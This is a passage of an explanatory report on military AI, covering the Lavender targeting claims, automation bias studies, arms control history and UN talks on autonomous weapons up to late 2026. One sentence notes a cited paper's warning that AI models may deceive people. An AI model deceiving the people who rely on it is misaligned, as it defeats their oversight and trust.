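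### Lavender and Gaza

The most detailed public claims about an AI targeting system's errors concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

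According to the officers, staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were right. The army then let units act on Lavender's list without examining the data behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The people Lavender wrongly marked included police officers, relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name.

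If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A check that only catches women would have removed very few of them. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. A hundred people sharing the list could have spent half an hour on each name and finished in 23 days. So if the reviews were short, that was a choice about staff and priorities rather than a requirement of the technology.

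The Israeli military disputed the report. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also said it doesn't carry out strikes when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also doubt part of the story. Citing a later Washington Post article, they write that the reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. Nobody has published the records that would settle this. But if an army lowers the minimum score for an attack, it gets more targets and more mistakes from the same software, so the error rate depends on its commanders as well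 as its programmers.

The officers also said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If an army carried out ten such strikes and each killed 15 bystanders, 150 bystanders would die. At a 10 per cent error rate, so would one person whom the software had marked by mistake. Perfect software would have saved that person and possibly the 15 bystanders around him, but not the other 135. If the officers' account is right, the rules about acceptable harm affected the number of civilian deaths far more than the accuracy of the list did.

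### Experiments on people who check machines

Armies answer most worries about errors by promising that a person will check the machine. This check helps only if the person can tell when the machine is wrong. People can accept bad advice from a machine (automation bias) or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion).

The largest experiment on this in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. Each person answered, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

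People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking a machine.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less bias and judged better when to trust the algorithm. This supports the view that armies can train people to check AI properly, although the cadets also differ from the public in many ways besides their training. The study is weaker evidence about officers in a war. The cadets were students answering a 12-minute survey, not officers under fire with hundreds more targets to assess, and fewer than half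 of those invited volunteered to take part.

Good software can make checking worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The combination can still be an improvement, as an invented example shows:

| | Weaker software | Better software | Better software, five times as many targets |
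|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| Share that people catch | One half | One fifth | One fifth |
| Wrongful attacks | 50 | 16 | 80 |

With better software, the chance that any one attack is wrongful falls by two thirds, even though people have become careless. But if the army also attacks five times as many targets, it carries out more wrongful attacks than before. The claims that AI makes strikes more accurate and that it kills more civilians could therefore both be true. Andreessen's prediction is about total deaths, so he would need to show either that the number of attacks won't grow much or that the extra attacks will end wars sooner.

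### The Patriot and the Vincennes

People supervising a weapon can fail to catch its errors. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, approved the shot. Ten days later, Patriots shot down an American Navy jet after a similar mistake. Three airmen died in the two accidents.

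Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made worse by a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. In the Tornado case, a person was formally in the loop, but the crew had little training in questioning the software and almost no time to do so.

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but sailors told the captain it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, in which the crew, under extreme stress, replaced the system's correct output with its own wrong judgement.

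Arkin cites the Vincennes as an example of why he wants robots. Investigators concluded that the sailors expected an attack and fitted the evidence to it, a mistake psychologists call scenario fulfilment. A program with no expectations or fear would not have made this mistake. But the ship's equipment also contributed. Its large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to read changing numbers on small screens during the battle.

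A rule that crews should trust the computer would probably have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, and a rule that they should doubt it would have done the reverse. Crews need to know when their system tends to be wrong and have enough time to act on that knowledge. Neither accident shows whether people or machines make more mistakes, because such cases become famous for ending badly, and nobody writes reports about the thousands of aircraft that crews and computers identified correctly.

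### Whether to fight at all

A government can choose every target well in a war it should not have started. Feldstein told O'Connor that targeting systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

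There is no public evidence that anyone used Maven for advice on whether to attack Iran, so it would be unfair to attribute this to Maven. Nor is there public evidence that most of the AI armies use today informs decisions about going to war. The war is evidence against the idea that faster targeting wins wars by itself, but it hardly tests Andreessen's claim about strategic advice. Experiments in which language models played leaders in simulated crises don't support his claim either, because the results depended heavily on the rules of the game.

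AI could help leaders most by showing them what a rival is doing. Scharre gave Rodriguez the example of the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when satellite pictures and other intelligence let the United States see the preparations and warn its allies. The warning helped Ukraine's allies prepare, although it did not stop the invasion. Scharre thinks AI could make surprise attacks harder to hide.

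Scharre also described VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s meant to estimate how likely an American surprise attack was. Soviet agents collected supposed signs of an attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. Their superiors rewarded them for sending reports, so they sent worthless ones, and the computer had no better data. Modern software could analyse the reports far better, but its estimates would still depend on the information people chose to give it.

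### The comparison nobody has published

Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, even though the public remembers the horrific ones. Researchers can count crashes and miles for both kinds of driver, but there is no public count of targeting mistakes made by people using AI software, by people working without it, or by the software alone.

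An army could test whether AI improves targeting decisions by using past targets whose true nature investigators have since established. It would hide the answers and give the same targets to analysts without AI, analysts with AI, and the software alone, with the same evidence and a realistic time limit. It would have to count both the civilian sites wrongly recommended as targets and the military targets missed, because a system could avoid every school by recommending nothing.

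Such a test would need many targets, because mistakes are fairly rare. If unaided analysts were wrong 2 per cent of the time and AI reduced this to 1 per cent, each group would need about 2,300 targets for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The United States struck more than five times that many targets in Iran in 38 days, but it can learn from those strikes only if it later establishes what it hit, including the people it killed by mistake.

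Lewis told O'Connor that this checking matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because an army that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse. He also wants armies to ask for software that helps prevent civilian harm, such as a program that searches target lists for schools. They rarely ask for it, he said, so companies don't supply it.

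## What nuclear arms control suggests about limiting AI weapons

Rival governments agreed to limit nuclear weapons when they feared the same disaster, when neither was far ahead, and when each could see roughly what the other was building. AI weapons most clearly fail the last condition, because a weapon's autonomy depends mostly on software, which is hard for a rival to observe. Treaties on lasers, landmines and poison gas suggest that some limits can hold with little inspection, but mainly when armies can do without the weapons.

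### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The 1946 proposal that Oppenheimer helped write included no penalties for cheating, because its drafters did not want to seem to distrust the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko replied five days later by proposing that countries ban nuclear weapons first and discuss how to check on one another afterwards, the reverse of Baruch's order.

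Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until controls were in place. Under Gromyko's, it would give them up before anyone could find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union was doing so, under a crash programme Stalin had ordered in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's files which show that he later agreed to add inspections to the Soviet proposal, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and thought Stalin knew that Truman would not give up his.

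Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. The dispute over whether inspections or limits should come first could easily recur with AI weapons. A country that thinks it is ahead will want inspections before it accepts limits, while one that thinks it is behind will want limits first, because inspections would reveal how far behind it is.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered

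The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was an unequal bargain. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while all others had to promise not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament talks. Italian officials complained of "second-class status", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), and Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty.

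Most countries joined anyway, partly because a promise not to build the bomb is worth more if the neighbours make it too. For the same reason, Pakistan would not sign without India, and Argentina and Chile held back because of Brazil. The superpowers also wanted the treaty badly enough to work together. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a "tacit partnership" between them, formed when the US defence secretary thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973.

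In the mid-1960s American intelligence agencies thought as many as 15 countries had reasons to build the bomb. Only five more had done so by 2008, and South Africa had given its weapons up. It is hard to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed to this. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whom the National Security Archive cites, gives more weight to domestic politics and leaders' concern with staying in office.

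A similar bargain over AI would offer much less. Few countries could build a nuclear reactor without help in 1968, but anyone can download a capable AI model today. Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, call the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, and smugglers have already taken large numbers of them to China. Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually, so a treaty would have no obvious threshold to forbid countries from crossing.

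The treaty also had a loophole that would be much wider for AI weapons. In 1968 a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", with everything it needed for a bomb, then withdraw and build one quickly. An army whose drones already have cameras, recognition software and a pilot's approval button is in a similar position, because it may only need to remove the button to make them autonomous.

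### Counting silos from space

Soviet leaders had long refused to let foreign inspectors into their country. In 1972 the superpowers avoided the problem by limiting things that satellites could see. The SALT I interim agreement froze the number of fixed launchers for long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, each with up to 100 interceptors and 100 launchers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017). A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site per country.

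Each side used what the treaty called "national technical means", mainly satellites, to check that the other was complying. Article XII, in the text kept by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, forbade each country to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. This monitoring worked because a missile silo takes months to dig, which gave the other side time to notice and object.

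Satellites did not settle every dispute. After the freeze, American analysts saw new Soviet silos, which the Soviet Union said were launch-control posts. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists the silos among the alleged violations. The superpowers had set up a joint commission to discuss such cases in private.

SALT I limited launchers rather than warheads because satellites could not see inside a missile. The United States and the Soviet Union then fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers hardly changed. If a treaty limited the number of drones, armies could similarly make each drone more capable by improving its software.

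### Whether the same conditions hold

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present. They found that states weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, and usually give military value more weight. Agreements also last longer when the rule is simple, few countries have to agree, and each can tell whether the others are complying. The table combines their findings with the history of the nuclear treaties.

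| Condition | Nuclear agreements | AI weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fear | Each superpower could destroy the other | Strong for nuclear decisions, weaker for drones |
| Rough parity | By 1972 neither had a decisive lead | The United States and China are probably close, but neither can be sure |
| Few parties | Two for SALT I | Dozens of states, as well as companies and armed groups |
| Countable objects | Silos, submarines and radars | Drones, but not the software in them |
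| A way to detect cheating | Satellites, and later inspectors | Little before an attack, some evidence afterwards |

The two sides could reach parity without having equal numbers of each weapon. SALT I left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054, which the Americans could accept because they had more bombers and warheads. Military AI has no comparable figures for negotiators to trade against each other.

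*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Tefera and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time of mutual vulnerability. The 1972 agreements suggest that trust matters less than they claim, since neither superpower had to take the other's word for anything important. Those agreements do support the point about vulnerability, and few governments yet feel as vulnerable to a rival's drones as both superpowers did to missiles.

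### The same drone with different software

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two were hard to tell apart from outside. Because they carried different warheads, inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off. The June 2026 paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* uses this case to show that AI inspectors lack a comparable method, because a drone's software gives off nothing that an instrument outside the drone could measure.

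An army could let inspectors read its code, but this would show a rival how to fool its drones. The army could also install different software after the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth note that an update can reach a whole force far faster than a country can build missiles. The violation could also be much larger, since one update could make 100,000 drones autonomous overnight, while a hidden silo adds one launcher.

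Cryptography might one day help with secrecy, because researchers have developed ways to prove that a particular program produced a particular result without revealing the program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which one proof took 803 seconds for a single output from a medium-sized language model. A drone's recognition software is much smaller, and an army could produce the proofs after a battle. But a proof shows only which program produced that result, and an army could leave out the runs it wanted to hide.

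### Limits on what outsiders can see

States could ban a class of drones that might be autonomous, rather than only those that are. Cold War treaties did this with missiles, banning conventional ones along with nuclear ones because nobody could easily tell them apart. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones. Such a ban would be easy to check, but Ukraine will not give up its small drones while Russia is attacking.

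Armies would give up less under a limit on endurance. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that can fly for ten minutes can travel only about 17 kilometres, whatever its software does, while one that can fly for six hours can travel 600. Engineers can estimate endurance from a captured drone's battery or fuel tank, and a software update can't enlarge either. But the limit would also take away long-range drones with human pilots, which armies want too.

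States could also regulate behaviour that rivals can observe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their captains to keep clear of each other's ships and not to simulate attacks on them. A similar agreement could set how close an uncrewed vessel may come to a warship and how it must signal before it fires, regardless of how each navy programmed its vessels. This approach suits the sea in peacetime much better than a battlefield, and it can't cover software that advises commanders, because rivals can't observe it.

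### Records of who authorised an attack

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that inspectors check attacks afterwards instead of checking weapons beforehand. ICRAC (2018), a group of academics who favour limits on military robots, repeated the idea because proving that software has no autonomous option is "virtually impossible". Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes how the system would work for a remotely operated drone:

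1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. The drone makes its own record of the attack. The army keeps both.
2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections or over a secure link.
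4. Months later, it asks for the original records of some attacks and computes the codes again. If they match, nobody has changed the records.

Random checks could be quite effective. If 1 per cent of the recorded attacks lacked human control, a random check of 300 records would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such attack. The records would also show how long each operator spent on a decision, which would help establish whether the control was meaningful.

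An army could cheat by not recording its autonomous attacks, or by staging a recording with an operator at the controls. Altmann accepts that researchers still have to study cheating systematically. Jamming could also leave records incomplete. A drone that destroys itself has to send its data before it strikes, so if the enemy cuts the link, the record ends before the strike. Armies may also refuse to keep such records because they could be evidence of war crimes.

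Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the army's control. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) proposes examining wrecked drones. A drone that can't receive commands probably chose its own target or followed a programmed route, and one without a chip suited to AI probably didn't choose its own target. He would also look for reactions too fast for a person and swarms too large for the available operators. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, which had cameras but no antennas, are the kind of evidence he describes. A missing antenna isn't proof, since a pilot may have steered the drone through a fibre-optic cable, but the spool would usually leave traces. A more careful army could hide this evidence by encrypting its drones' computers or making them self-destruct.

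### Test practices, hotlines and chips

Governments can also try to reduce accidents without limiting weapons. CNAS (2021) examines the benefits and drawbacks of such confidence-building measures. For example, two armies could explain to each other how they test autonomous weapons before fielding them, without sharing the software or the results. Neither could be sure that the other followed the procedures it described. But if one army learned that its rival skipped a useful test, it might still want to recommend the test, because a malfunction on either side could start a fight.

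A hotline would let one government quickly tell another that an attack was a mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out, a government calling about an AI weapon might not know why it fired or whether it would do so again. The paper recommends that states agree on how to communicate before they deploy autonomous weapons. A promise to ground every weapon of the same type would be more convincing than an apology, partly because the other side could see whether the promise was kept.

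The most developed proposal is to inspect computing hardware, but it was designed mainly to prevent artificial superintelligence, not to limit weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes moving nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. It argues that large data centres would be fairly easy to check because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Monitoring chips could help limit the large models that armies might use for planning, but not the small programs in drones. For weapons themselves, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military factories as highly feasible within two to four years, but describes secrecy and a lack of political will as large obstacles.

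### Maas's three lessons

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. He argued that norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can bring about arms control. He also argued that promises of meaningful human control are largely inadequate, because complicated systems will have accidents even with that control.

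The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main evidence on whether norms can limit weapons. It made going without nuclear weapons normal, although it also had inspectors and the support of two superpowers.

Scholars call groups of experts who influence policy "epistemic communities". In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, defended missile defences because they protected people. American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues, at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere, that such defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, though cost and unreliable technology also contributed to that decision. AI experts may find it harder to have this influence because more of them depend on companies with a stake in the outcome, as McNamara points out.

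The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are "normal" in some systems because the parts are so complex and closely linked that a small fault can spread in ways nobody predicted, too fast for anyone to stop it. Maas thinks many military uses of AI will be like this. The argument is persuasive for a network that connects sensors, target lists and weapons across a region, but weaker for a drone that spends ten minutes over an empty field, where little else can go wrong. The argument therefore supports limits on the scale of systems and the connections between them, as well as a person at the controls.

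### The call for AI researchers to help

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, want AI researchers to become one of these expert communities. Their June 2026 paper argues that diplomats can't write enforceable rules about dangerous AI capabilities until someone can define and measure them. They make three main proposals:

- Researchers should develop verification tools, including agreements on which code, data and logs inspectors may see, and should study whether limits on computing power would work for military AI alone.
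- They should study how adversaries can cooperate, partly by simulating negotiations. AI models might eventually take part in international expert groups.
- They should find ways to measure gradual losses of human control, so that armies notice before it is too late.

The proposal on computing power relies on a guess that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally. Fujimoto and Benz say researchers still need to test this. Self-targeting drones are an obvious counterexample. The paper also suggests including AI models in expert groups, which is odd because it warns at length that such models may deceive people. The suggestion would make more sense once the verification tools existed.

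Fujimoto and Benz discuss several objections. Openness can expose weaknesses to an enemy, and some scholars think arms control upsets the balance of power or can't change what rivals want. Their strongest example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no formal verification. Biology, like AI, has many private companies, widely available knowledge and mostly peaceful uses. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). AI companies could make the same complaint. Better tools from researchers would remove a technical excuse for refusing inspections, but the commercial and military reasons would remain.

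### Lasers, landmines and poison gas

In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The treaty has no inspectors, yet it has held well. It is narrow and still allows armies to use "dazzlers", lasers that blind only temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth stress that it bans a purpose rather than a technical feature that engineers could work around. An 1899 ban on poison gas covered only projectiles that spread it, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead.

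A ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people could copy the ban on blinding lasers, which let armies keep dazzlers. Armies would keep piloted drones as the substitute. But an enemy can jam many piloted drones, which could give armies a reason to break the ban. Few armies ever thought they needed to blind anyone, so the laser ban shows that a rule can survive without inspectors when few armies want to break it.

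The 1997 landmine treaty is a harder test, since mines are useful. It bans anti-personnel mines completely and relies on members to report that they have destroyed their stocks. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the ban looks simple because its drafters hid the exceptions in the definitions. They think simplicity matters especially in wartime. Between the world wars, governments tried to allow submarines and bombers but restrict how armed forces used them, and those limits collapsed. In 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain retaliated against Berlin, and both sides stopped holding back from bombing cities.

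Diplomats are now discussing limits on where autonomous weapons can operate, for how long and against which targets. These limits make sense for the reasons campaigners give, but they resemble the rules that failed. A flat ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to remember and harder to interpret loosely. But if each side kept to the ban only because the other did, a single mistake like the one over London could end it.

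The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 may seem the closest model for AI because it covers materials with many civilian uses. Members declare their facilities and inspectors visit them. States declared 97 chemical weapons production plants, and inspectors have confirmed that most were destroyed. Members can also demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of a member they suspect of cheating, but none ever has. The model depends on inspectors taking samples of substances, which they cannot do with software. The treaty also built on an old taboo against poison, and gas is less useful than it looks because soldiers can wear masks.

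### What stigma can do without inspectors

Stigma can influence countries that never sign a treaty. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty but used almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after 1991. It also stayed out of the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, but the last American manufacturer of these weapons, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing weak demand and the political climate. Tefera and colleagues recommend using the process behind that ban for autonomous weapons. Willing states left a forum where any country could block a decision and negotiated separately. They set a deadline, allowed votes and admitted campaigners, and 111 states signed the resulting treaty.

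A weapon can carry a stigma only if people know who used it. Minefields remain after a war, and doctors can recognise the effects of nerve gas. But a government accused of using an autonomous drone can reply that a pilot was in control, as the makers of the Kargu-2 did. Stigma can work without factory inspections, but only if investigators can examine wreckage and publish what they find.

Fear of retaliation often restrains armies more than shame does. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas in its camps but did not use gas against armies that could retaliate with it. Bashar al-Assad gassed Syrians who could not retaliate. Great powers might likewise refrain from using autonomous drones against each other but use them against weaker enemies.

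Stigma also weakens when a country feels threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, though Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The five that left announced their reasons and followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure, which gave other countries more warning than an overnight software update to an AI weapon would give.

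## Talks, national policies and company limits on AI weapons since 2013

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments agreed to start writing an international agreement on them, but left open whether it would be binding. For now, the main limits are national policies, which governments can rewrite, and AI companies' terms for their customers, which the Pentagon has fought.

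### How one state can block the CCW

Most of the rules about weapons in the CCW, adopted in 1980, are in its five protocols, which cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A state can join some protocols and not others. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to be the sixth protocol. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. A state that stays silent counts as agreeing, but a single objection can stop a protocol, a mandate for talks or even a meeting's agenda.

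Consensus is hard to reach among so many states, even if nearly all are willing. If each of the 128 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be about 28 per cent (0.99 to the 128th power). Diplomats improve these odds by dealing with objections in advance, usually by weakening the text.

A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia or the United States could let the others adopt one and stay out. But they still have reasons to block it, because allies and campaigners would use it to criticise them and it could stigmatise weapons they plan to use. Magnus Løvold, who reports on the talks from Geneva and is sympathetic to a treaty, describes the consensus practice as a de facto veto. Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the most recent protocol,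 on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003.

### From 2013 to 2025

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. They held three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a formal expert group, which has held most of the talks since. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

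The next review conference, in December 2021, ended without agreement on any controls, as Klare describes in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Amnesty International blamed opposition from Russia and the United States, and campaigners began to say they might need a separate process.

In 2023 the parties agreed on wording that both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept. They told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report by the end of 2026. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called this a "carefully crafted formula". Supporters could treat the elements as a first draft, while opponents could treat them as a list of ideas. In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop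 Killer Robots (2023).

### The report of September 2026

The expert group finished its report early on 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Every state present, including Russia and the United States, accepted the report only after major cuts to the text.

The Washington Post reconstructed the last day from documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours revising the text, Yu (2026) reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*. At one closed session, the UN's cameras were off and campaigners had left the room. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, according to 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report from China's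 state news agency, Xinhua.

The cut that attracted the most attention removed a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes this requirement as a key safeguard. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists several other cuts, and delegates named more when they discussed the report the following week.

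| Subject | What the report kept | What negotiators removed |
|---|---|---|
| People's role | Control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law | Human review of targets that AI has selected; human approval of major changes to a weapon's mission |
| The weapon's behaviour | People must be able to understand its use and expected effects | Requirements that it be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable |
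| Prohibitions | Limits on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | An explicit ban on unpredictable weapons |
| Wider standards | Humanitarian law applies | References to ethics and to other international law |
| Before use | Measures to reduce risks | References to design and development; legal reviews after a weapon is modified |

These deletions mainly affect later talks, because supporters now have to persuade Russia and the United States to restore each provision. Provisions in an agreed report would have been hard to remove. The deletions did not make any weapon legal, since the report was never going to be binding.

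The report also contains an agreed description of the weapons, which the talks had lacked for a decade. On the last day, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how he interpreted it, according to a UN transcript. He said a weapon is covered if it is capable of attacking autonomously, whatever its makers designed it for. It is not covered if it attacks only a particular group of targets that people have identified, such as one tank formation. It is covered if people give it a whole category, such as "tanks", and it chooses which ones to attack. Under this interpretation, an army could not exempt a drone by saying that it was designed for a pilot. But a government that dislikes the chair's interpretation can argue that only the text counts.

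### The vote of 163 states

On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote took place in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and can pass a resolution by majority. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained.

The committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons four years in a row. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) covers the second resolution, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) covers the third.

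| Year | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the draft elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument |

The number of countries voting for the resolutions has hardly changed, but the requests in them have grown steadily stronger. The United States voted for the first resolution and against the latest.

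Some of the 163 governments may have voted for the resolution without wanting a binding treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist. Those 98 are a large majority of the countries that have taken a clear position, but General Assembly resolutions don't bind the CCW.

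### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028 to produce a draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within a year. In a video message, Guterres asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

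Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) explains that the dispute was about the rights of observers, who include campaigners. The main argument came later in the week and was about a few words. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the drafts:

| Stage | What states would do |
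|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or some other "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
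| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates said Russia's chief negotiator had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Under the final text, the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. States will decide only after that whether it should be a binding protocol, and any one of them will be able to veto that decision too.

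The outcome disappointed campaigners. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that calls it a collapse, but the Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called it a significant step forward. Thöni told reporters that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows with restrictions, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

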